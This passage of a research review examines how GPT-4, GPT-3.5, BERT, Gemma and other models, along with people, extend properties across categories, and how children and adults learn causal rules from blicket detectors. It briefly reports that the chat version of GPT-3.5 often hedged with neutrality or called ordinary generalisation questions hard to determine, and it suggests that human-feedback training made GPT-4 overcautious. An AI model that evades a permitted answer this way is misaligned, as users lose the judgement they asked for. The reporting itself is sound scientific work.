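But GPT-4 can't only be counting premises, since it got the general non-monotonic arguments right in two domains. In one example, it compared "crows and peacocks have property P" with "crows, peacocks and rabbits have property P" as evidence about all birds. It preferred the shorter argument and explained that rabbits are not birds, so the fact about rabbits contributes nothing. As Han and colleagues point out, this reasoning would make the two arguments equally strong. GPT-4 may do better on the general arguments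 because "all birds" names the category that matters, which makes it easy to see that rabbits fall outside it. "Bees" doesn't indicate the relevant category in this way. However, these explanations are single responses and may not describe how the model chose.

For diversity, it was people who failed to show the effect. They didn't significantly favour the more diverse premises in any domain, and they favoured the less diverse ones for vehicles in the general form and for mammals in the specific form. GPT-4 did show the general effect for mammals and birds. Han and colleagues suggest that their participants saw so many kinds of animals and vehicles that the differences within a pair no longer stood out. Earlier studies had also found the diversity effect to be fragile. Kindergarteners, for instance, showed similarity, typicality and specificity effects but no diversity effect.

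GPT-4 agrees with the textbook account of human reasoning more than these 110 people do, which could mean that it is less human-like here or just better at the task. Its training text probably included the 1990 paper, which may have helped, although Han's group had generated most of the test items themselves. A model can show the effects of similarity without having read any psychology, since Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, produced them by training models on facts about invented things.

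Asymmetry and the inclusion fallacy were also unreliable in people, each appearing in only one domain. A few human results were close to the significance threshold, with p = 0.06 for specific monotonicity, general diversity and the inclusion fallacy in mammals, so the counts in the table exaggerate some differences. A model that differs from people on the inclusion fallacy may be avoiding a mistake. GPT-4 preferred the logically safer argument for birds, but the chat version of GPT-3.5 committed the fallacy for both mammals and birds.

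### Rating one argument at a time

Each pair of arguments isolates one effect, but in ordinary arguments several effects can conflict. For example, flamingos and albatrosses are very different from each other, which should make them good evidence about birds, but neither is a typical bird. Han and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 1,168 single arguments, 600 with two premises and 568 with one. They recruited 610 people to rate how likely the conclusions were on a scale from 0 to 100.

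The researchers measured agreement with a Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. To check their procedure, they also tested 40 people on 36 of Osherson's original arguments and got a correlation of 0.65 with the rankings from 1990. This is decent agreement, but it shows that the human data are noisy. Participants disagreed so much in their ratings of general arguments with two premises that the researchers did not interpret differences between models on them.

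As a benchmark, the researchers applied the similarity-coverage model to similarity ratings that people had given in an earlier study. Psychologists built this formula for such arguments, so a general-purpose language model that matches it has done well. On specific arguments, the formula's predictions agreed with people's ratings better than GPT-4's did for mammals and birds, while GPT-4's agreed better for vehicles. The differences were fairly small. The researchers tried five prompts and kept the one that agreed best with the human ratings, so the results again slightly overstate how well GPT-4 matches people.

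Oddly, for general arguments with one premise, GPT-3.5 agreed with people better than GPT-4 did in all three domains, and GPT-4's ratings for mammals did not correlate with people's. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to generalise from one animal to all mammals. They have some evidence from the chat version of GPT-3.5, which had similar training. Almost a quarter of its responses to general arguments mentioned neutrality or said that the answer was difficult to determine. If they are right, GPT-4's ratings of these arguments don't show what it could infer.

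### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A model could rate arguments badly because it misjudges which animals are alike, or because it judges this correctly but uses the information badly. To distinguish these explanations, Han and colleagues asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of categories from 0 to 20. They then put these ratings into the similarity-coverage formula and compared the result with the model's ratings of the arguments.

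If the formula agrees with people better than the model does, the model has useful knowledge of similarity that it fails to apply. If both agree equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that a better reasoning procedure would help. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at above 0.6 in all three domains, and GPT-3.5's at above 0.4.

For specific arguments, the formula applied to GPT-3.5's similarities did better than GPT-3.5's own ratings in four of six sets and worse in none. With GPT-4's similarities, it did better than GPT-4's own ratings in three sets and worse in two. So GPT-3.5 seems to have had more information about the animals than it used in its ratings, while GPT-4 used its information about as well as the formula would. For general arguments with one premise, the formula improved on GPT-4's ratings in two of three domains, which fits the idea that GPT-4's ratings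 were too cautious about broad conclusions.

Han and colleagues got the similarity ratings by prompting the model, so the ratings are also behaviour and don't directly measure its internal representations. The formula's coverage term averages over 24 categories, which cancels some of the noise in individual ratings, and part of GPT-3.5's improvement could come from this averaging. Closer agreement with people also doesn't necessarily make an inference better.

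### When similarity is the wrong guide

Similarity explains much of how people extend blank properties, but people also use causal knowledge. They find it easier to believe that rabbits share a property of carrots than that carrots share a property of rabbits, presumably because rabbits eat carrots. They also think bananas are better evidence about monkeys than mice are. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 one example of each kind, and both answers matched people's and mentioned diet. In a third example, the correct answer was that fleas and butterflies are better evidence about sparrows than fleas and dogs are. GPT-4's answer was again correct, but its response included the false claim that birds are more closely related to insects than to mammals.

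GPT-4 had more trouble when the property wasn't blank. If poodles can bite through wire, German shepherds almost certainly can. Knowing that Dobermanns can is weaker evidence, because Dobermanns are stronger than poodles. GPT-4 chose Dobermanns as the better evidence because they are more like German shepherds. It made the same kind of choice in all four examples where the property should have overridden overall similarity. In another, it chose chickens over tigers as evidence about whether hawks gather large amounts of food at once, because chickens and hawks are both birds. Han and colleagues call these single responses "little more than anecdotal", but the responses suggest that success with blank properties may not extend to real ones.

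### How the evidence was chosen

The similarity-coverage formula predicts that adding an orangutan will weaken the argument about bees, but it doesn't explain why people should reason that way. One explanation is that people assume somebody chose the facts to be helpful. *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, a 2003 paper by Douglas Medin and colleagues, is one source of this idea. Suppose an informant knows that flies have property P and wants to tell you that bees have it too. Mentioning flies is useful, but mentioning an orangutan as well would be strange unless the property had little to do with insects.

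Bayes' rule makes this precise. In a simpler case, tigers alone seem better evidence about all mammals than tigers and lions together. Suppose that property P belongs either to 4 big cats or to all 20 mammals in a small world, and that both hypotheses start out equally likely. If the informant picks at random from the animals that have the property, a tiger has probability 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1/20 under the second. The posterior for all mammals is then (1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/4), or about 17%. If the informant picks again and names a lion, the likelihoods become 1/16 and 1/400, and the posterior falls to about 4%, because drawing two big cats from all 20 mammals would be a suspicious coincidence.

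Now suppose that a biologist decided to test a tiger and a lion before knowing anything about the property. Under both hypotheses, both animals have it, so the results don't favour either hypothesis, and the probability that all mammals have the property stays at 50%. The two cases differ only in how the facts were chosen. Psychologists have found that people's judgements depend on how they assume the facts were chosen.

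Han and colleagues take GPT-4's preference for the longer arguments as a sign that it may not consider how the premises were chosen. That is plausible, but the fly and orangutan items could be explained in other ways. If only insects had the property, bees would be likely to have it, and the orangutan rules that possibility out. A person could therefore become less confident about bees without thinking about an informant. GPT-4's answer could also be reasonable, because if someone tested a fly and an orangutan at random and both had the property, it might be so widespread that bees have it too.

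Keeping all the premises in one category makes a better test. If people are told that brown bears have property P, they find this better evidence that buffalo have it than if they are told that brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears all do, because the three bears suggest that the property is specific to bears. The sampling account can produce this result, but the similarity-coverage model can't, because the smallest category is mammals in both cases and the extra bears can only increase coverage. GPT-4 rated the three-bear argument slightly stronger, and its explanation was that this argument showed the property in a wider range of animals, but Han and colleagues tried this only once.

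### Later tests of suspicious coincidences

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested this idea with many more items, using numbers instead of animals. In the number game, a computer program produces numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce some other number. If the program gives 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "even numbers" or "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only 7 powers of two, so each example favours "powers of two" by a factor of about 7, and all three together favour it by a factor of about 360.

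The researchers gave 146 such sets to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and compared the answers with existing data from 606 people. They checked which rule best matched each pattern of yes and no answers. A learner who notices suspicious coincidences should move towards the narrowest rule as the examples accumulate. People clearly did this, but the models mostly did not when given only the basic instructions, though GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. Llama answered yes to 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people, so it was hardly distinguishing between rules.

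When the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as being even or a power of two, GPT-4o answered much like people, and several other models moved in the same direction on at least one of the tasks. GPT-4o had already identified nearly all of these properties correctly when asked about them directly. It also improved when the prompt contained two worked examples that explained an answer by naming a rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can prefer narrow rules when the prompt supplies the possible rules.

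This gives another explanation of Han's result. GPT-4 may have failed with the orangutan because it never considered the hypothesis that only insects have the property. If it had, it might have taken the sampling into account. However, Han's best prompt asked GPT-4 to reason before answering, so a general request to think was not enough. The number game also doesn't show whether GPT-4o understands sampling or just prefers the most specific description available. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same examples with two different accounts of who chose them and why, which Padmanabhan's group didn't do.

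Bazigaran and Sohn's *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* also used the number game and found a different contrast between people and models. People generalised either by mathematical rule or by closeness to the examples, while models relied more on rules. The models also needed more examples than people, who could generalise from one.

Some newer models do respond to how broadly a premise is stated. Children from the age of four extend a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less readily after "bears", and least after "some bears". *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated this experiment with models that accept images. Of ten models checked beforehand, two could reliably recognise the animals and understand "all" and "some". Both showed the same order as children and adults. The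 effect is subtle because "bears have property P" doesn't specify how many bears have it. However, the experiment doesn't test whether the models consider why someone chose to mention bears.

Nobody appears to have published results for 2025 or 2026 models on Han's two datasets, although both are public. Reasoning models would be especially interesting to test because they might generate the missing hypotheses on their own. It isn't known whether they would still treat the orangutan as extra evidence about bees.

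## Where property induction comes from in training and inside the model

If all birds have a property, then robins have it, and so do penguins. Logically, anyone who knows that both are birds should be equally sure about both, even though robins are more typical birds. Psychologists call this step from a category to its members property inheritance, and they have long disagreed about how people do it. One account is that people store a taxonomy, a tree with robins under birds and birds under animals, and apply what they know about birds to everything under birds in the tree. The other is that people compare robins with birds and extend the property to robins if the two are similar enough.

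As Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic explain in *Semantic Memory Redux*, the tree reduces how much you have to learn. If you store "breathes" once, under "animal", you don't have to learn it again for every breed of terrier. But it should then take longer to confirm that an Airedale is a living creature than that it is a dog. Some experiments on familiar categories found this delay and others did not. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people invented hierarchies, so that prior knowledge could not interfere. The delay appeared in only one of their four experiments, where people had memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. They conclude that people can reason through a stored tree but avoid doing so when possible.

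*Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) tested the inference itself. In one argument, all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, so all stereos do. People often failed to treat such arguments as certain, even when they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. Their judgements tended to follow the similarity between the two categories. *The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) gives the example that people find the argument from all animals to all mammals stronger than the one from all animals to all reptiles. It also reports a similar mistake with real properties. Participants accepted 72% of statements like "All sofas have backrests" but only 51% of statements like "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests".

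Researchers can study the same dispute in language models, and in more depth than they can in people. They can change a value inside a model to see whether its answer changes, and they can control what the model learns about the categories.

### Early tests

In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) taught new properties to BERT and two similar models by changing their weights. They first fine-tuned each model to classify sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. They then trained it briefly on a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", and measured how strongly it classified "a sparrow can dax" and "a zebra can dax" as true. They reset the weights before each new trial. All three models extended new properties more strongly within a category than outside it.

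This could have happened just because animals in one category shared many properties in the fine-tuning sentences. The researchers therefore looked at six animals, including dolphins, whales and snails, that shared more of these properties with another category than with their own. The models still favoured the animal's own category. But this controls only for the fine-tuning data. The models had already been trained on a lot of text about whales, and may have represented them as similar to other mammals for reasons that the property lists don't capture.

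Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) then tested inheritance from the prompt in *COMPS*. They used sentence pairs with invented names, such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly", and compared the probability of "can fly" with its probability when the wug was a penguin. Averaged over 22 models, the correct version got the higher probability 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also succeeded on 41.3% of the items for which they had got the underlying fact (whether a robin or a penguin can fly) wrong, so some of the successes can't have come from applying that fact.

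Adding a second animal made the test much harder. If the prompt says that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, the model should assign a higher probability to "can fly" after "a wug" than after "a dax". Accuracy was 59.2% when the irrelevant sentence came first, but 47.2% when it came second, just before the conclusion. In that second order, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 26 points below the 50% expected from random guessing, even on items where it got the underlying fact right, so it must have been favouring the most recent name. Misra and colleagues did not test people, who might also find the extra sentence distracting.

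These models had no examples of the task. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models up to six worked examples. In each set of examples, the correct name was always mentioned first or always mentioned last, so a model could learn either the inference or a rule about position. In some test items, the position rule gave the wrong answer.

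With the original sentences, the examples helped most models, often until they did about as well as their knowledge of the animals allowed. Given instructions but no examples, the models without instruction tuning performed at chance. The researchers then turned the same items into questions, such as "Which one of them has a flat tail?", with the two invented names as the possible answers. Many models then followed the position rule, and some did worse than chance when it was wrong. This is probably because the models had to choose between the names, which differ in position, whereas in the original version they predicted the property. The four instruction-tuned models stayed above chance on both versions, although one, OLMo-7B-Instruct, preferred the first name even after six examples in which the last was correct.

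### Are robins daxable?

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) measured how much inheritance depends on similarity, which none of these experiments was designed to do. They used a blank property, asking the model, "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and telling it to answer yes or no. They then computed the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers' combined probability.

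They paired 44 categories of everyday things with their members to make 2,016 pairs, such as toys and dolls. They then added an equal number of pairs with non-members, for a total of 4,032. Half of the non-members were the most similar they could find, and half were the least similar. They did this twice, using a different measure of similarity each time. One measure was based on the contexts in which words appear in text. The other, SPoSE, was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

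The four models were instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They favoured "yes" for members and "no" for non-members in 79% to 90% of pairs, a score called taxonomic sensitivity. When the premise said that birds are daxable and the question asked whether robins "have feps", the models favoured "no" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just answering "yes" whenever two things were related.

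The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity. The rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.42 for the text measure and between 0.59 and 0.68 for SPoSE. The SPoSE figures need some caution, because the researchers represented each category by the average of its members. Members therefore resemble their category partly by construction, and the correlation will pick up some of the effect of membership. Individual pairs separate the two better. These are the answers of the larger Gemma model about garden tools:

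| If garden tools are daxable, are these? | Garden tool? | Similarity (SPoSE) | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hoses | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spears | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A model that used only a taxonomy would treat shovels and hoses alike, and one that used only this kind of similarity would be surer about spears than about hoses. Gemma did neither, and all four models' averages showed broadly the same pattern. Members usually got more than 50% whether or not they were similar to the category, while even similar non-members seldom did, except with Llama 3 on the SPoSE pairs.

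Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people, too, may use category membership to judge whether a property carries over and similarity to judge how strongly. We can't tell from Sloman's experiments, because they included no non-members, such as bats in an argument about birds.

The researchers also reversed the question and asked whether birds are daxable if robins are. This doesn't follow with certainty, so a model that follows strict logic should stop saying "yes". The models switched from "yes" to "no" in only 24% to 49% of cases. Not switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also generalise from robins to birds. The rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The smaller Gemma model had the lowest rate, 24%, but a different prompt raised it to 55%.

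### Swapping one value between two prompts

A model could produce the garden-tool answers by working out membership and similarity separately and combining them at the end, or by using a single internal value that already mixes them. Rodriguez's group looked for such a value with distributed alignment search, a method for finding where a network represents a particular piece of information and testing whether the network uses it.

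As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers hypothesized that part of these activations represents whether the second thing is a kind of the first. To test this, they needed two prompts with different answers, such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are (no) and whether robins are daxable given that birds are (yes). They ran the robin prompt and recorded the activations at one layer and token. They then ran the orchid prompt, replaced part of its activations at the same layer and token with the recorded values, and let the model finish. If the replaced part represents category membership, the model's answer about orchids should change to yes.

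Choosing what to replace is hard because networks often spread one piece of information over many numbers. Imagine an activation of only two numbers, where their sum represents membership and their difference represents something else. The orchid prompt gives (1, 3) and the robin prompt gives (6, 4). Copying the first robin number into the orchid activation would change both the sum and the difference. To change only membership, we need the sum from the robin prompt, 10, and the difference from the orchid prompt, −2. The result is (4, 6), which differs from the robin activation in both positions.

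A real activation has thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations matter. The method therefore learns a rotation, which describes the same activations with a new set of axes, and learns how many of those axes to swap. It adjusts both until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Rodriguez's group trained it on 3,000 prompts and tested it on about 1,000 others. The share of test swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

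A method this flexible might find an effect where none exists, so the researchers trained a control version with the meaningless labels "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". The control always scored lower, which suggests that the method had found something about the task rather than just forcing the output it was trained to produce.

The swaps worked best at the end of the second noun in the middle layers (around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma) and at the end of the prompt. At the best locations, they produced the predicted answer 80% to 90% of the time. They did little at the first noun, as we would expect, since the model hasn't yet read the second noun and can't compare the two.

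The researchers then tested the same learned swaps only on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, which are dissimilar members and similar non-members. For pairs chosen with SPoSE, accuracy fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. For pairs chosen with the text measure, it fell by only 3 to 5 points. When they trained the method on pairs where membership and similarity always agreed, accuracy on the conflicting pairs also dropped in every model and at every location. They conclude that the models' representations of taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled".

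The drop could simply reflect the models' own errors, which are more common on conflicting pairs, because the score compares the altered answer with the correct one. If Gemma treats spears as partly garden tools, a perfect transfer of that membership value will count as a failure. The best swap accuracies were about as high as the models' accuracy on unaltered prompts, which fits this explanation. Even if it is right, the models would be using a graded membership value that similarity affects, rather than a clean yes or no read from a stored tree.

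Similarity alone doesn't easily explain another result. On the measures used here, similarity is the same in both directions, so a value that recorded only similarity should work equally well with the nouns reversed. In the larger Gemma, swaps at the second noun that had changed "no" to "yes" did so in only 7% to 8% of cases after the reversal, compared with 71% to 77% in the smaller Gemma. The larger model may therefore represent which category contains which, although the swaps might also have failed because the method was never trained on nouns in that order.

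### Training a model on an invented taxonomy

Gemma and the other models were trained on a lot of text about birds and garden tools, no doubt including plain statements that robins are birds. We can't tell from their behaviour whether they learned the taxonomic tree from such statements or from the properties that birds share. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the whole taxonomy.

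The training text describes eight invented entities at the ends of a tree that splits in two at three levels. It states only their properties, in sentences like "bisder gruffles deakly". Each entity has six properties. It shares all six with its sibling, four with the two entities in the neighbouring pair, and two with the other four entities. Because the text never names a category, a model can discover the tree only from which entities share which properties.

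The researchers started from partly trained versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, and mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text for 5,000 steps. In each batch of 32 text sequences, four contained the invented facts, which made up roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens. The models were trained only to predict the next token, unlike those in the 2022 experiment on daxing robins, which had been trained to judge properties.

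One extra property, the probe, appeared with one entity but never with its sibling, the target. For instance, if "bisder" and "ruper" were siblings, the model might see "bisder chubbles bragely" but never "ruper chubbles bragely". Each of the other six entities had its own extra property, such as "chubbles rourly", which served as a control. "Ruper" never appeared with either ending, so the model couldn't choose between them by recalling facts about "ruper". If it gave "bragely" a higher probability than "rourly" for "ruper", it had to be generalising from the sibling.

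The measure of this preference is the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over wordings of [log p(probe | target) − average over controls of log p(control | target)]

If a model gives the probe ending a probability of 4% and each control ending 1%, the advantage for that wording is log 0.04 − log 0.01, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. An advantage of zero means that the sibling has no more influence than the unrelated entities. The researchers averaged the advantage over 12 wordings, 10 of which had not appeared in training.

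The advantage became clearly positive in both Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text and left only the probe and controls. This is strong evidence that the shared properties caused the generalisation, because nothing else in the text linked "ruper" to "bisder". Both the facts and the generalisation faded within a few hundred steps of ordinary training once the invented sentences stopped.

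The tree also appeared in the activations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded each entity's activations at a middle-to-late layer and used a program to match the entities into the most similar pairs, then the pairs into groups of four. This reproduced the true tree exactly for OLMo 2 and almost exactly for Pythia. It did not reproduce the tree before the training on invented facts. The program always returns a tree of this shape, so only a match to the true tree is evidence. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a random arrangement would rarely be right.

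This makes the dispute about people look less like an either-or choice. The models stored no links marking one thing as a kind of another, but anyone could reconstruct the taxonomy from the similarities between their activations. The experiment can't show whether category or similarity guides the inference, because the tree has no items like a hose or a spear, for which the two would lead to different inferences.

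### Why larger models generalised less

Models that had seen more ordinary text before the invented facts generally ended up with a larger induction advantage, but larger models had a smaller advantage. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest generalised most strongly, and OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters generalised more strongly than the version with 7 billion. All of them trained on the same invented facts for the same number of steps.

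The researchers propose that a large model can quickly memorise every fact separately, while a small one has to save effort by treating similar entities alike. In a partial test of this explanation with Pythia, the larger models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller advantage in the first 1,000 steps. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that fast memorisation prevents generalisation. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference.

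The result also doesn't mean that bigger commercial models are worse at property induction. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and the researchers think that larger models may need more exposure before they group the entities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in Han's experiments, but on a different task, in which the prompt contained the new property. In practice, a large model that has just learned some new facts may recall them well without extending them to similar cases.

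### When the prompt and the weights disagree

In-context induction about robins and sparrows draws on both kinds of learning, because the new fact is in the prompt and the knowledge of birds is in the weights. Sobotka and colleagues reproduced this combination with 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and OLMo 2. They trained the models only on the shared properties. The probe and control properties first appeared in the prompt, which listed one entity for each.

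As the prompt repeated this list, the models came to favour the probe over the controls for the target entity. Nothing in the prompt grouped the target with its sibling, so the models must have used the grouping in their weights to determine how far to extend the new property. The smaller Pythia model could not be tested this way because it failed even to repeat a property that the prompt had already given to the same entity.

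In another experiment, the prompt conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Training had grouped one entity, E1, with E2, but the prompt listed properties for all the entities as if E1 belonged with E3. As the lists grew, the models' tendency to extend the probe property from E1 to E3 overtook their tendency to extend it to E2, although they had seen far more evidence for the old grouping in training.

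Retraining worked less well. A model trained on one taxonomy and then on another that regrouped the same names gradually lost the old grouping, but it learned the new one less well than a model without the earlier training. Context therefore seems to be an easier way to change how these models generalise, at least while it stays in the prompt.

Two things limit what we can conclude from the prompt overriding the earlier grouping. First, the models may not have built a second taxonomy. E1 and E3 appeared with the same phrases in the prompt, so a simple tendency to continue both names in the same way would give the same result. Second, the earlier grouping was recently learned and weak, of a kind that fades after a few hundred training steps without support. A model trained on text about robins from the start might keep its existing grouping even when a prompt groups robins with whales.

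The taxonomy is much neater than anything in nature, with eight entities, equal branches and no exceptions like flightless birds. The invented facts also appeared in every batch. When the researchers spaced them out more, the models failed to memorise them and had nothing to generalise from. They repeated the experiment on the 160-million-parameter Pythia with the much larger batches of its original training, where the invented facts were only about 0.1% of the tokens. The model still favoured the probe over the controls, but the difference took longer to appear. The researchers expect a larger or messier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, but nobody has tested this.

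Real categories also overlap, and the right one depends on the property. Rodriguez's group point out that bears and whales probably share details of their arteries because both are mammals, while tigers and eagles might share a habit of studying their food before attacking. A single tree can't give both answers, since it puts tigers closer to whales than to eagles for every property. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake about dogs that bite through wire. An invented taxonomy in which entities belong to several overlapping groups could be used to find out how training produces such mistakes.

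## Causal over-hypotheses: learning what kind of rule a machine follows

Suppose you have emptied five bags of marbles, each filled with a different single colour, and you draw one green marble from a sixth bag. You would probably bet that the rest are green, although you hadn't seen a green marble before. If the first five bags had held mixtures, you would have much less reason to bet on green. You learned an over-hypothesis from the single-colour bags, which is a general belief about what kind of rule to expect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term in 1955.

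Charles Kemp and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical model in 2007, which Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, summarises. In terms of marbles, each bag has its own mix of colours, and a number α describes how mixed the bags tend to be. The learner estimates α from the bags it has already seen. If there are two colours, equally common overall, the probability that the second marble from a new bag matches the first is:

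P(match) = (1 + α/2) ÷ (1 + α)

If the estimate of α from the earlier bags is 0.1, this is 95%. If the estimate is 10, this falls to 55%, so the first marble barely helps predict the second.

Young children learn over-hypotheses about words. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for things that shared a shape. They then expected new names for unfamiliar objects to go with shape too. Cacioli tested whether small language models generalise in the same way, after training them on sentences in which each invented noun had a fixed shape but varying colours and textures. The models always preferred the right shape for nouns from training but were at chance for new nouns. Cacioli concludes that they had formed no over-hypothesis. However, the test seems to have given the models a new noun with no example of the object, then asked them to choose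 between two shapes. Even a learner with a perfect over-hypothesis would have to guess, just as it would if asked the colour of the sixth bag before anyone had drawn a marble from it.

### The blicket detector

Better tests use the blicket detector, a toy machine that Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. The machine is a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look no different from other objects. Under a disjunctive rule, any single blicket turns the machine on. Under a conjunctive rule, two or more blickets must be on the machine together.

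The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows, and each answer depends on the other. If an object does nothing by itself, it can't be a blicket under a reliable disjunctive rule. Under a conjunctive rule, its failure is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule can deal with both questions together:

P(blickets, rule type | data) ∝ P(data | blickets, rule type) × P(blickets | rule type) × P(rule type)

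Each hypothesis is now a set of blickets and a rule type. This version uses the sign ∝, meaning "is proportional to", because it leaves out the final division by the total. The last term expresses the over-hypothesis as the probability of each rule type before the learner has seen these objects.

Take three new objects, D, E and F. The machine stays off with D alone and with E alone, but turns on with D and F together. Suppose the machine never malfunctions and each object is a blicket with probability 1/2, so the eight possible combinations are equally likely. Under a disjunctive rule, F must be a blicket and D and E can't be. Only one combination fits, so the data have probability 1/8. Under a conjunctive rule, D and F must both be blickets and E could be either, so the data have probability 2/8.

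Now suppose the learner gives the conjunctive rule a prior of 0.1:

conjunctive: 0.1 × 2/8 = 0.025
disjunctive: 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125

D is a blicket only under the conjunctive rule, so its probability of being a blicket is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.1125), or 0.18. If the prior is 0.9 instead, the same calculation gives 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.0125), or 0.95.

| Prior on a conjunctive rule | D is a blicket | E is a blicket | F is a blicket |
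|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1 |

Two learners can therefore see the same three events and reach opposite conclusions about D without either of them reasoning badly.

A learner could get from 0.1 to 0.9 by watching the machine with other objects. Suppose A and C each fail alone but turn it on together. If blickets never failed, this would rule out the disjunctive rule. But if they sometimes fail, A could be an ordinary blicket that didn't work the first time. If a blicket on a disjunctive machine fails one time in ten, and conjunctive machines are reliable, the pattern is about 5.3 times as probable under the conjunctive rule. A learner who starts out giving the conjunctive rule a 10% chance then rises to 37% after one such set of objects, 75% after two and 94% after three. A learner who starts at 1% only reaches about 60% after three. Lucas, Gopnik and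 Griffiths (2010), in *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships*, used this kind of model to predict that adults, who have seen far more machines than children, would be slower to accept an unusual rule.

### Children and adults

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction more fully. In the first experiment, 32 four-year-olds and 138 university students watched an experimenter put objects on a machine. For some participants, two of the objects activated the machine only as a pair, while for the others, each object worked individually or not at all. Everyone then saw the same ambiguous events with new objects: D alone failed three times, E alone failed once, and D and F together worked twice. Repeating D's failure makes it harder to blame on bad luck.

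After the conjunctive training, children said D was a blicket 66% of the time, compared with 19% after the disjunctive training. For adults, the figures were about 23% and 6%. The adults also responded to the training, but even after the conjunctive training most of them did not call D a blicket.

Two other explanations were possible. D had been on the machine when it lit up and E had not, so children might have been naming whatever they associated with the light. Adults might have understood the machine but been reluctant to call an object a "blicket" if it didn't work alone. To test these explanations, Lucas and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the machine turned on in half of the events with D and half of those with E. They also asked participants which objects they would use to turn it on.

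After conjunctive training, 92% of children called D a blicket and 68% called E one, so they still distinguished the two. Only 25% of adults called D a blicket. Of the 25 children in the conjunctive group, 21 chose more than one object to turn on the machine, while none of the 25 children in the disjunctive group did. Most adults (18 of 28) chose a single object even after conjunctive training, which suggests that the difference between children and adults wasn't just about the word "blicket".

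A further group of children had no training, and 42% of them called D a blicket. This is close to the 32% in the disjunctive group, so children may also expect disjunctive rules by default but give them up more easily. Lucas and colleagues fitted a model that describes a continuous range of rules:

P(machine turns on | n blickets) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

Here b is roughly the number of blickets needed, and g is how sharply the machine responds to that number. With g = 5 and b = 1.2, for instance, one blicket turns the machine on 27% of the time and two turn it on 98% of the time. The prior that best fitted the adults had an average b of 0.2 with a variance of 0.05, so they were nearly certain that one blicket would be enough. The prior that best fitted the children had an average b of 1.2 with a variance of 1.9, which allows for many kinds of machine.

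Adults showed the same preference when the researchers replaced blickets with flowers that make a toy bear sneeze. Of 27 adults, 25 blamed F and none blamed D. But the preference can change. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that adults identify conjunctive rules much more often when they can choose the tests themselves. The 2014 results also don't show that children's priors are the reason for the difference between children and adults. Children might have priors similar to adults' but explore unlikely explanations more readily, and Lucas and colleagues note that this would produce virtually the same answers in their task.

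### GPT-3 and PaLM at the machine

The first test of language models on this kind of problem was a text version of an experiment on children. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed two blicket machines, one striped and one dotted, to 85 four- and five-year-olds, then let them explore a third. In two of the four conditions, called "given hypotheses", the demonstrations showed that one machine was conjunctive and the other disjunctive. In the other two, "not given hypotheses", the demonstrations were ambiguous. In each pair of conditions, the third machine was conjunctive for some children and disjunctive for others.

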